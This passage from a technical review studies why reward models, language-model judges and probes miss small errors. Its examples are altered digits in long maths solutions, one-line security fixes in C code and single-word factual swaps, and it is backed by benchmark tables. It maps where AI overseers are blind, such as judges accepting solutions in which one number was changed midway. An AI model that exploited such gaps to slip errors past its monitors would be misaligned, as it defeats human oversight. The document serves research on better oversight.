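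Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, using the middle-layer vector at the number's last token. The probes again recovered the last digit almost perfectly, but that token always contains the last digit, so this doesn't show that the model had combined the number's tokens. Recovering the remainder after division by 7 does require combining them, and the probes performed at chance on it in all seven models tested this way.

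### From reading a digit to checking it

An overseer mostly has to judge whether a digit is right, rather than name it. This usually means comparing it with another digit, such as the corresponding one in the invoice number from the user's request. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so a linear read-out can't do it even if it receives both digits' circle coordinates. The dot product of the two points would work, since it is 1 when the digits match and at most 0.81 when they don't. Attention computes dot products, so a transformer could make the comparison before the read-out.

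#### Comparing numbers without checking the sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that seem to detect when two numbers match. They gave four small language models word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. In one problem, Jane has 5 + 8 apples. When the solution gave the sum as 13 but ended with "Jane has 16 apples", or gave the sum as 16 but ended with 13, three of the models usually noticed the error. Certain heads in the lower and middle layers, which the researchers call *consistency heads*, attended strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when they matched.

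These heads don't help if the solution gives 16 in both places. All four models had great difficulty with such errors, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, judged both the erroneous solution and its error-free version correctly in only 12% of cases. Yet every model could complete the sum with 100% accuracy.

The order of the layers seems to be part of the explanation. A linear probe could read the correct sum only in the later layers, after the middle layers had already compared the digits, so the sum came too late for the model's own check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied a vector from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The experiment covers only sums of two single-digit numbers, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

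#### Detecting an error from the inside

A probe can read the later layers directly. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and examined its vector at the equals sign, just before it answered. They tried to read the first digit of the answer, where the model made most of its errors.

A probe that predicted the digit as a single linear score, rounded to the nearest whole number, failed. A probe that projected the vector onto a plane and read the angle was right about 92% of the time in the last layers, and so was a classifier with a separate linear score for each of the ten digits. We would expect this if the digits lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one digit from the others, but no single direction puts all ten in order, because 9 is next to 0.

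Probes could also read the correct digit more than 90% of the time, even though the model's own answer was wrong in half of the examples. Most of the error detectors exceeded 90% accuracy on sums by comparing the two readings, and they reached 80–90% on the steps of simple worked solutions.

These probes monitor a model as it produces an answer, whereas a reward model reads an answer that may come from another model. A reward model usually computes its score with a single linear read-out. None of the five detectors worked that way, so the results don't show that such a read-out could find the same errors. A wrong first digit also changes the sum by at least a hundred, while the slip from 128 to 129 changes the number by one.

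### Wrong numbers in long solutions

The most direct test of a wrong number in a long text is an audit of language-model judges, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026). They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems, typically thousands of tokens long, and made four altered copies of each. In one copy, they changed a single number about halfway through to a similar one, for example by adding 1 or swapping two digits. The number never appeared in the question or the final answer. Three judges then checked whether the reasoning was sound, with instructions to look for errors even if the final answer was right.

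| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed midway | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number midway through a solution had no measurable effect on any judge, regardless of the size or exact position of the change. The judges missed it in competition solutions with a median length of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and in school-level solutions with a median of 3,700.

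The number of changed tokens doesn't predict these misses. A near miss in the final answer is the same kind of edit as one halfway through, but V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions with a near miss in the final answer. They accepted more solutions when the answer was replaced everywhere than when only the final answer was changed, even though replacing it everywhere changes more of the text. Like the consistency heads, they responded mostly to whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

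The size of the error did matter when the wrong answer ran through the whole solution. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of such solutions when the answer was within 1% of the correct one, but only 26% when it was more than twice the correct one. So distance along the number line predicted some of the misses, but only for this kind of error.

Accepting a solution doesn't prove that a judge missed the changed digit. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used each altered number, and a lenient judge might dismiss a wrong number as a slip if no later step used it. They also didn't examine the judges' reasoning or internal vectors, so it's unclear whether a judge represented the wrong number clearly and ignored it or never registered it. Probes at the altered number could help distinguish these cases.

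#### The pull of a correct answer

Frontier models also tend to approve bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 on solutions with correct answers. The solutions had missing, shuffled or circular steps, or the question lacked a necessary premise. Recent models graded 17–48% of these solutions as flawless. They often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. In smaller open models, replacing the internal representation of the correct answer with that of a wrong one flipped many verdicts. The study's flaws didn't include changed digits, but a similar habit of checking for the expected answer would explain why the judges in the audit missed a wrong number in the middle.

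*C2-Faith* (2026) examined which altered steps o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, detected when acting as a judge. The steps the model caught tended to contain concrete mathematical objects such as fractions, roots and sums, while those it missed tended to contain procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". A wrong number may therefore be easier to catch in an explicit equation than in a passing remark.

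In chemistry, a single wrong number can make a description fit a different molecule. *MolErr2Fix* (2025) tested whether language models could find errors in such descriptions. The best F1 score for wrong position numbers was only 7.9%. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. The task has no final answer, so a correct one can't have led the models to overlook the errors. *MolErr2Fix* attributes the misses to training data that emphasise fluent style over atom counts and positions.

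## Code: one changed line

When developers fix a security flaw, they often add or change only a line or two. The old and new versions of the function then form a minimal pair, because an overseer should reject the old one and approve the new one. Public code repositories contain thousands of these pairs, so researchers don't have to invent the edits.

For example, this function in the C language handles a packet from a network:

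```
void store(struct packet *p) {
    char buf[64];
    if (p->len > 64) return;
    memcpy(buf, p->data, p->len);
}
```

The first line inside the braces reserves 64 bytes of memory, and the last copies in the packet's stated number of bytes. The line between them is the fix. Without it, a 500-byte packet would overwrite the memory beyond those 64 bytes, which an attacker could exploit to take control of the program.

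The right verdict also depends on code elsewhere. If every function that calls `store` already discards packets longer than 64 bytes, the version without the fix is safe. If another file defines `len` as a number that can be negative, a length of −1 passes the check, `memcpy` treats it as a very large positive number, and the version with the fix is still dangerous. An overseer that reads only `store` receives the same text for a given version whatever the other code does. The distance between a safe case and a dangerous case of that version is therefore zero in every coordinate system, and no training can help the overseer tell them apart.

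In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest that it may be impossible to judge a function in isolation. *SecCodePRM* (2026), which trains a reward model to judge code security, similarly gives missing context as the reason some general models are poor at detecting flaws in code fragments.

### How far a fix moves an embedding

Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, used five language models for code to compare 3,789 functions with their patched versions. The pairs come from PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues' collection of real flaws in C and C++ programs. To get each function's embedding, Farhad and Dass averaged the model's final-layer vectors over all the function's tokens.

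The table converts each cosine to the distance between two vectors of length 1, and to the slope a read-out would need to go from −1 to +1 over that distance.

| Model | Mean cosine | Distance | Slope | Median cosine | Distance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.9988 | 0.049 | 41 | 0.9998 | 0.020 | 100 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.9970 | 0.077 | 26 | 0.9995 | 0.032 | 63 |
| CodeT5-770m | 0.9867 | 0.163 | 12 | 0.9979 | 0.065 | 31 |
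| CodeT5-base | 0.9834 | 0.182 | 11 | 0.9978 | 0.066 | 30 |
| UniXcoder | 0.9767 | 0.216 | 9 | 0.9929 | 0.119 | 17 |

The medians describe a typical fix better, because a few large patches pull the mean cosine down.

Before rescaling, CodeBERT's vectors are about 18 units long and the median distance between two versions of a function is 0.34, so a slope of about 6 is enough. Comparing that median distance with the spread between unrelated functions is more useful.

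The figures Farhad and Dass give for CodeBERT allow a rough estimate of this spread. The dot product of two nearly identical vectors is close to their squared length. Across the pairs it averages 339 with a standard deviation of 13, so the length varies between functions with a standard deviation of about 0.36. This variation alone is about as large as the movement a typical fix causes, and functions also differ in direction. A read-out could still separate the versions if it used a direction along which unrelated functions vary little.

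Averaging over tokens also makes the cosines high by construction. Suppose a function has 500 tokens, each with a vector of length 1, and a fix replaces 10 of them with tokens whose vectors are at right angles to the old ones. The average moves by at most 0.028. If the average has a length near 1, the cosine is still about 0.9996, even though the vector of every edited token has changed completely. The table is therefore weak evidence about an overseer that reads individual tokens' vectors, or one that reads only the last token's vector, as most reward models do.

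Farhad and Dass treat the similarity as a reason to doubt the patches. They gave each pair a higher score the less the fix had changed the function, then ran three standard code-checking tools on the patched functions with high scores. At least one tool raised a security-relevant warning for about 61% of them. Such tools give false alarms, but some patched functions probably contain other flaws. An overseer is right to reject those even if the dataset labels them safe.

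### Judging each version separately

To build PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues collected functions that developers had changed in security fixes. They labelled a function vulnerable if it was the only one the fix had changed, or if a public vulnerability database identified it. In manual checks, 86% to 92% of these labels were correct. They then paired the vulnerable functions with their patched versions, keeping the 5,480 pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. They trained models on older code and tested them on the newest.

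A model judges each function separately, and a pair counts as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and passes the patched one. Otherwise, the model has flagged both, passed both, or flagged only the patched one.

| Model | Correct | Flags both | Passes both | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
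| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, judged 97.0% of single functions correctly but only 2.3% of pairs. The drop is less dramatic than it looks because only 695 of the 25,911 test functions were vulnerable, so a model that labeled every function not vulnerable would have been right 97.3% of the time.

StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 score imply that it flagged about 12% of all vulnerable functions and 0.6% of all benign ones. Within the pairs, however, it flagged 10.5% of the vulnerable versions and 9.4% of the patched ones. The model had learned something about which functions tend to be vulnerable, but patching a function hardly changed how often the model flagged it. The blind-spot argument predicts this, although missing context could have the same effect.

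Random guessing gets more pairs right than either model, but it reverses about as many as it gets right. Subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones shows how much more often a model flags vulnerable versions than patched ones. Guessing should score zero on this measure. GPT-4 scores 4.6 points and StarCoder2 1.1, so both do slightly better than chance at telling the versions apart.

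Ding and colleagues tried two remedies on UniXcoder. First, they increased the penalty for missing a vulnerable function up to 40-fold, in case the model was missing these functions because they were rare. With the threshold set so that the model flagged at most 0.5% of benign functions, it still missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones. Next, they trained it to move the representations of functions with different labels apart. The share of pairs it classified correctly rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, and they concluded that similar representations were not the whole problem. But this training mostly separated unrelated functions, so little of it directly trained the model to separate the two versions of the same function.

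### Judging both versions together

Models can do much better when they see both versions of a function at once. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 language models 200 single functions from PrimeVul, about half of them vulnerable, and 200 pairs. For each pair, the model saw both versions together and labelled each one.

Half of the models scored higher on pairs than on single functions. GPT-4.1 judged 59.8% of single functions correctly and 90.8% of pairs, and GPT-5 scored 67.3% and 80.3%. Some others did much worse on pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 54.5% to 25.6%, mostly because it flagged both versions, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 62.3% to 12.8%, mostly because it passed both. The newest of these models are from 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do.

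The paired test is easier in some ways, because the model sees both versions and can tell which line changed. A model that assumes exactly one version is vulnerable gets half the pairs right by guessing, and it can do better by choosing the version without the extra check. The missing context also matters less, because the rest of the program is usually the same for both versions. The version with the length check is at least as safe as the one without it, whatever the callers of `store` do.

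GPT-4.1's 90.8% suggests that it detects the changed line and can usually tell which version is safer. Its difficulty with single functions therefore probably has another cause, such as having to decide whether a function is safe enough without a second version for comparison. A developer using a language-model judge to check an agent's changes to a program could show it the code before and after each change.

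### Training on fixes

Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, tested whether training can teach a model to distinguish the versions when it judges them separately. They used 4,314 pairs from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and kept 432 of them for testing. Their method, also called PatchCon, trains CodeBERT to classify functions and adds a penalty when two functions with different labels have similar representations. For a pair with cosine c, the penalty is

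w · log(1 + exp((c − m)/τ)),

where m is a margin and τ is 0.07. The weight w is 2 for two versions of the same function and 1 for unrelated functions.

The penalty pushes the closest pairs apart only weakly. Its force on a vector is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two vectors, which shrinks as they get closer. If both cosines are well above the margin, the force at a cosine of 0.9998 is only about a twentieth of the force at 0.9. Doubling the weight makes up for little of this difference.

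Even so, the share of correct pairs rose from 4.9% with ordinary training to 32.6% with PatchCon. Lu and colleagues also tested intermediate versions of the method:

| Training method | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.9% |
| Training functions arranged in pairs | 9.0% |
| The same, reading up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512 | 23.8% |
| The same, with the penalty at equal weights | 27.1% |
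| PatchCon, with double weight on fixes | 32.6% |
| PatchCon without the pairs of versions | 7.2% |

Ordinary training failed even though its data contained both versions of each function, with opposite labels. Adding minimal pairs to an overseer's training data may therefore not be enough. Much of the improvement came from reading more of each function. If the changed line comes after the point where a model stops reading, the model gets the same input for both versions. PatchCon splits long functions into chunks and keeps the largest value of each coordinate across chunks, which also avoids the dilution caused by averaging.

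Length isn't the whole explanation. On pairs short enough to fit in one chunk, PatchCon got 35.3% right, compared with 27.2% for DELTA, an earlier method that also trains on vulnerable and patched versions. Some of the differences between methods may be due to luck, because Lu and colleagues trained each one only once. With the full penalty, for example, reading 1,024 tokens gave worse results than reading 512.

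The average difference between the two versions' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.004 with ordinary training to 0.18 with PatchCon. This could come from representations that are farther apart or from a steeper read-out. Either way, versions that started close together could still be told apart after training. PatchCon still reversed 12.0% of the pairs. The share it ordered correctly was 20.6 percentage points higher than the share it reversed, compared with 3.5 points for ordinary training.

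#### New flaws and small edits

The improvement carried over only partly to new flaws. PatchCon got 37.3% of pairs right when the training data included another function affected by the same reported vulnerability, and 24.0% when it didn't. On 111 pairs from vulnerabilities published more than a year after the newest one in the training data, it got 18 right and reversed 12, a split compatible with chance. DELTA got 14 right and reversed 2. Lu and colleagues rank PatchCon first because it had the most correct pairs, but they warn that the sample is small. If we subtract reversed pairs from correct ones, DELTA did better, with 12 to PatchCon's 6.

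The size of the edit did not reliably predict failure. PatchCon got 33.3% of pairs right when the fix changed one or two lines, but 21.4% when it changed more than ten. Small edits also had very different effects. Adding the condition `|| set->dead` to one function lowered its vulnerability score from 0.74 to 0.26. Another function scored above 0.99 both before and after a fix added a check that memory allocation had succeeded.

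Embedding distance predicted which models would succeed no better. Farhad and Dass found that a typical fix moved UniXcoder's vector about six times as far as CodeBERT's, with GraphCodeBERT in between. If models failed because the vectors before and after a fix were too close, UniXcoder should do best. But when Lu and colleagues trained all three with a slightly different weight on fixes, CodeBERT got 32.2% of pairs right, GraphCodeBERT 28.7% and UniXcoder 25.9%, the reverse of the predicted order. The comparison is loose, because PatchCon doesn't average over tokens and training changes the representations. A better test would measure separation in the vectors that each model's read-out receives.

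## What tests of reward models and judges show

The studies of negation, numbers and code each looked at one kind of small change. Benchmarks for reward models cover a wider range of answers and mostly count how often a model gives the better answer the higher score. If small edits to the text cause the errors, the errors should be most common in pairs whose wording differs least. If small movements in representation space cause them, they should be most common in pairs that the pretrained layers place close together, however different the wording. Most errors might also have some other cause, such as a bias toward long answers.

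### Subtle errors in different styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. In one right answer, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the right answer at 4.48 and the wrong one at 4.47. When the wrong answer also had a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

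The factual error barely changes the score, as the blind-spot argument predicts. But this is a single example, and we don't know how far the swapped word moved the model's representation. The representations of the two versions may have been close together, or they may have been far apart in a direction that the read-out ignores.

Few of the benchmark's pairs are as close as this one. For general chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. In the detailed versions, the wrong answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so the errors must often come with other changes. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer. The safety pairs contrast a refusal with a helpful answer, and the refusal is right only when the request is harmful.

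Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and other formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the right answer's style is more elaborate, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer's style is more elaborate. The best reward model of 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, the last of which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

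By a rough estimate from these figures, style affected the scores about as much as correctness did. This assumes that the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores follows a bell curve with the same spread in all three cases. An accuracy of 74.7% then means that the right answer leads by 0.67 standard deviations on average. Style adds 0.56 to this lead in the easy comparisons and subtracts 0.75 in the hard ones.

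The differences between subjects are some evidence against the idea that models misjudge answers because the edits are small. Two separate attempts at a program can differ throughout, whereas the chat errors are inserted into an existing answer, yet all 20 models in the paper's main results did worse on code than on chat. Skywork's model, for instance, scored 54.5% on code and 69.5% on chat. This is only suggestive, because checking a program may be harder than checking a fact. The same model scored 95.7% on safety, where the two answers differ obviously.

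Nemotron-340B-Reward, a much larger model, scores correctness and verbosity separately, but this didn't solve the problem either. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones in safety, while in maths and code the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results. Its overseer, also called RightDiff, is a language-model judge with 8 billion parameters that writes out a comparison before choosing an answer. It scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 66.2% to 74.4% for seven other trained judges, all from 2025 or 2026. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.7% for STEP-GRM, a judge from an overlapping group of researchers.

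| Overseer | Design | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff (2026) | Judge | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |
| STEP-GRM (2026) | Judge | 71.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 93.9 | 75.7 |
| JudgeLRM (2025) | Judge | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Judge | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Scalar read-out | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
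| ArmoRM (2024) | Scalar read-out | 67.8 | 57.5 | 53.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |

The gains since 2024 are mostly in maths and code, where a judge can work through the problem. In chat, the subject with inserted errors, RightDiff beats the best overall scalar model of 2024 by only 3.6 points. The benchmark has just 129 chat prompts, so this difference could be due to chance. JudgeLRM has the best maths score in the table, but in chat it does little better than guessing.

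Chen and colleagues describe RightDiff's chat score as a new record, but Liu and colleagues had already reported 78.6% for an older model, SOLAR-10.7B. That model was right more often in hard comparisons than in easy ones, so it evidently favoured plainer answers. Because the wrong answers in chat tend to be longer, this bias may have raised its chat score.

The table also doesn't establish that judges are better than scalar reward models. The RightDiff comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer family of scalar models that did very well on another benchmark.

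### Induced and natural mistakes

In most of the tests in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), an overseer has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. On factual questions, some of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by language models, and others came from models instructed to include subtle factual errors.

Malik and colleagues tried building this part of the benchmark with ordinary mistakes, with deliberately subtle errors, and with both. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. This is some evidence against edit size as the cause of reward models' errors, because if small edits were the cause, one would expect the subtle errors to be especially hard to catch. The evidence is weak because the answers with induced errors were freshly written and could differ from the good answer throughout,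 and because Malik and colleagues don't report how large the difference in difficulty was.

The subject knowledge in the overseer's pretrained model may matter more. One rejected answer in the dataset invents a "bat-smacking bonus" in cricket, which looks like an induced error and is easy to recognise as false. An ordinary mistake is text that a language model gave a high enough probability to generate, and a reward model built on a similar language model may score it highly for the same reason.

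Another part of the benchmark gives the blind-spot argument more support. It tests precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where a single letter can turn a good answer into a bad one. All 21 overseers in the paper's table of leading models had their lowest score on this part. Skywork-Reward-V2 did best with 66.3%, while Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. Smoothness is only one possible explanation. Overseers may also do badly because tokens hide the spelling of words from them, and because few of the comparisons in their training data are likely to depend on such rules.

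One-word differences can also be easy for overseers to score. For prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", an overseer does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. Replacing "red" with "green" is a harmless edit, while replacing it with "brown" is a harmful edit of the same size. This test comes close to measuring separation because it compares the distance between two classes with the spread inside one of them. The 21 overseers scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part.

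Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, so the effects of the pretrained model and the training data can be compared. On factual questions, switching between two sets of training comparisons changed the best score by 8 to 13 points for each of five pretrained models. In maths, the pretrained model mattered more. Reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 71.6%, ahead of one built on a Llama model ten times as large. Both the pretrained model's representation and the training comparisons therefore affect which errors an overseer catches.

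### Harmless edits that change the ranking

An overseer can also fail by reacting to an edit it should ignore. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to the answer pairs in an earlier benchmark, RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and the deletion of a word. They intended each change to preserve which answer was better. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for seven leading reward models with scalar read-outs and three leading judges.

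In one example, a reward model with 27 billion parameters reversed its ranking after a few words were changed without altering the meaning. In maths, swapping the formats of the two final answers could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. In the original data, every right answer had its result in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading, so a model could have learned to rely on the format.

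Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically even when the ranking stayed the same. These results don't fit an overseer that is simply too smooth in token space, which would give nearly the same score before and after any small edit, harmless or not. A reward model's score can evidently be steep along directions that don't matter and almost flat along a direction that does. A single measure of steepness, such as the Lipschitz constant, doesn't distinguish these directions.

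Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores, by adding the penalty

α · (r(y) − r(ỹ))²

to its training loss, with α = 10.

| Type of pair | Accuracy lost to paraphrasing, without penalty | With penalty | Accuracy on original pairs, without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 points | 1.4 points | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| Hard chat | 6.6 points | 6.4 points | 70.6% | 66.4% |
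| Safety | 11.8 points | 3.9 points | 84.6% | 78.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.9 points | 5.5 points | 86.6% | 84.9% |

The penalty made the model much less sensitive to paraphrasing in chat and safety, and also helped with other kinds of change not seen in training. But accuracy on the original pairs fell everywhere, including on the hard chat pairs, which differ subtly. One possible reason is that paraphrases and real errors move the representation in overlapping directions, so flattening the score for one also flattens it for the other. A developer who trains an overseer this way should also check it on minimal pairs.

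### Biases that apply to every answer

Many reward model errors have nothing to do with small edits. Fein and colleagues added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer had this hedge, the accuracy of their five reward models dropped by 22.6% on average. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it.

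One test of length used correct answers to school maths problems, each in a concise version of about 170 words and a wordy one of about 480. An older reward model scored the wordy versions higher. Several newer ones scored the concise versions higher, and tended to rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

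These failures are smooth. The same hedge lowers the scores of answers on many subjects, and much of the effect lies along a single direction in representation space. A score that changes steadily along one direction is a very simple function, so the spectral-bias results suggest that an overseer would learn it early. Spectral bias may therefore explain more about the errors overseers learn to make than about the failures they never learn to detect.

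#### What the correction implies

To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues average the vectors h of answers that have the feature, such as a hedge, and subtract the average for answers that don't. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p. They then replace h with

h − (p · h) p,

which has no component along p. With a linear read-out, the new score is

w · h − (w · p)(p · h) + b = (w − (w · p) p) · h + b.

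Removing p from the representation is therefore the same as removing it from w. The correction reduced the length and hedging biases without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. So the representation already held most of the information needed to judge these answers, and the biases came from how the read-out weighted it.

The correction could also help with minimal pairs without moving their representations apart. In an earlier example, the average scores of good and bad instructions were 0.2 apart and the standard deviation in each class was 0.4, so a single threshold misclassified about 40% of instructions. Suppose most of that spread came from length, and removing the length direction reduced the standard deviation to 0.12. If the averages stayed 0.2 apart, the gap between them would rise from 0.5 to 1.7 standard deviations, and the error rate would fall to about 20%.

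However, the correction only removes information, so it can't help when two vectors nearly coincide. It also depends on finding a direction that carries the bias and little else. Fein and colleagues suggest that it works poorly on flattery and writing style because these features are entangled with quality and with one another in the training data. Removing one direction may then shift the bias to another.

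### Reading one vector or writing a comparison

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, from a single vector, even if the answer is hundreds of tokens long. It therefore never compares the tokens of two answers directly.

A linear probe has the same limitation, but a developer can choose which layer and token position it reads. This choice can matter a great deal, as it does for the language models whose late layers work against negation. Probes for arithmetic errors also did well on cases where the model's own answer was wrong. The RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 results above don't include probes, so we can't rank probes against the other designs.

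#### Adding up evidence from every token

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model can still serve as an overseer. Leaving out constants, its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x),

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer and π₀ is the probability from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" changes the term for that word directly, as well as the terms for later words.

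Liu and colleagues compared this design with scalar read-outs trained on the same four datasets. The DPO models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher on RM-Bench overall, but without the reference model they scored lower than the scalar read-outs on every dataset. The sum over tokens is therefore not enough by itself to produce the advantage. These averages also don't show whether the advantage is larger for small errors.

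#### How a judge can make a small difference larger

A judge that receives both answers at once can use attention to compare each token in the second with the corresponding token in the first, much as the consistency heads described earlier match digits. If the judge then writes that one answer has "superposition" where the other has "entanglement", that sentence becomes part of its context. The one-token difference between two 400-token answers is then much easier to attend to, because a short sentence states it directly.

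Writing also makes a judge's verdict depend on a chain of discrete choices, whereas a scalar read-out is one smooth function of a single vector. If the judge always picks the most probable next token, a slight shift in probabilities can change which token it picks, and that can change everything it writes afterwards. A read-out's score can change by at most its slope times the distance between two representations, but this bound doesn't limit how much the judge's final verdict can change.

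RightDiff is designed to use this ability. The judge lists the differences between two answers, quoting from both, and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion and picks a winner. In training, it gets a reward only if it picks the right winner, and a larger one if its differences and criteria also match those in a reference list.

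#### Does the comparison determine the verdict?

A written comparison is useful only if the verdict depends on it. When Chen and colleagues continued training the judge with rewards only for right verdicts, its RM-Bench score fell from 73.5% to 71.8%, and the share of right verdicts without support from the reference list rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. With their full method, the score was 76.1% and the share of unsupported verdicts was 5.1%. Language models produced the reference lists, so the share of unsupported verdicts partly measures agreement between models.

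*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, the STEP-GRM paper, reports the same problem. Training a judge on verdicts alone raised the accuracy of its final verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The paper suggests that such a judge picks a winner from superficial features and then writes reasons to support the choice. If so, the written comparison would not help it detect a small difference, and the verdict could still come from an overall impression that varies smoothly with the two answers.

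Asking for a comparison isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues' baseline, which was only instructed to list differences, was right on 68.2% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human feedback. Accuracy was 74.5% after training on example comparisons and 77.7% with the full RightDiff method.

Judges lose the advantage of direct comparison when they rate answers one at a time. When Malik and colleagues had judges rate answers this way from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several answers to the same prompt the same rating. A scalar reward model can at least give two answers scores that differ by 0.01. The best evidence that seeing both texts helps with minimal pairs still comes from code, where GPT-4.1 did far better when it saw both versions of a function.

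Neither scalar reward models nor judges are clearly ahead on RewardBench 2 as a whole. The scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 came first with 84.1%, followed by a judge with 82.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another judge, scored 89.8% in maths, compared with 77.6% for the Skywork model, but only 75.5% on factual questions, compared with 84.6%. As on RM-Bench, the judge's advantage was in a subject where it could work out the answer.

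### Measuring distance and error on the same pairs

The benchmarks measure how often overseers make mistakes, while the embedding studies measure how far an edit moves a representation, mostly using different texts and models from the benchmarks. To tell whether distance in input space or in representation space matters, researchers would need to measure the size of the edit, the distance between the representations and the overseer's error on the same pairs of texts.

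The pairs would need small edits that move the representation far, small edits that barely move it, and extensive rewrites of both kinds. Each harmful edit would need a harmless counterpart of the same size, as in the texts Frias wrote, so that the researchers could compare distance with spread. They should take the vectors from the pretrained model, at a layer and token position chosen in advance. The two answers in each pair should also match in length and style.

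If errors were more common for smaller edits among pairs whose representations were equally far apart, that would support the original blind-spot argument, which is about tiny changes to the text. If errors were instead more common for closer representations among edits of equal size, the argument would hold in representation space. Also measuring the distance along w would show whether the read-out used the available separation between representations.

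Such an experiment wouldn't have to be large. About 290 pairs per group, or about 1,200 for the four combinations of edit size and distance, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. RM-Bench already has 1,327 prompts, and the weights of many leading reward models are public.
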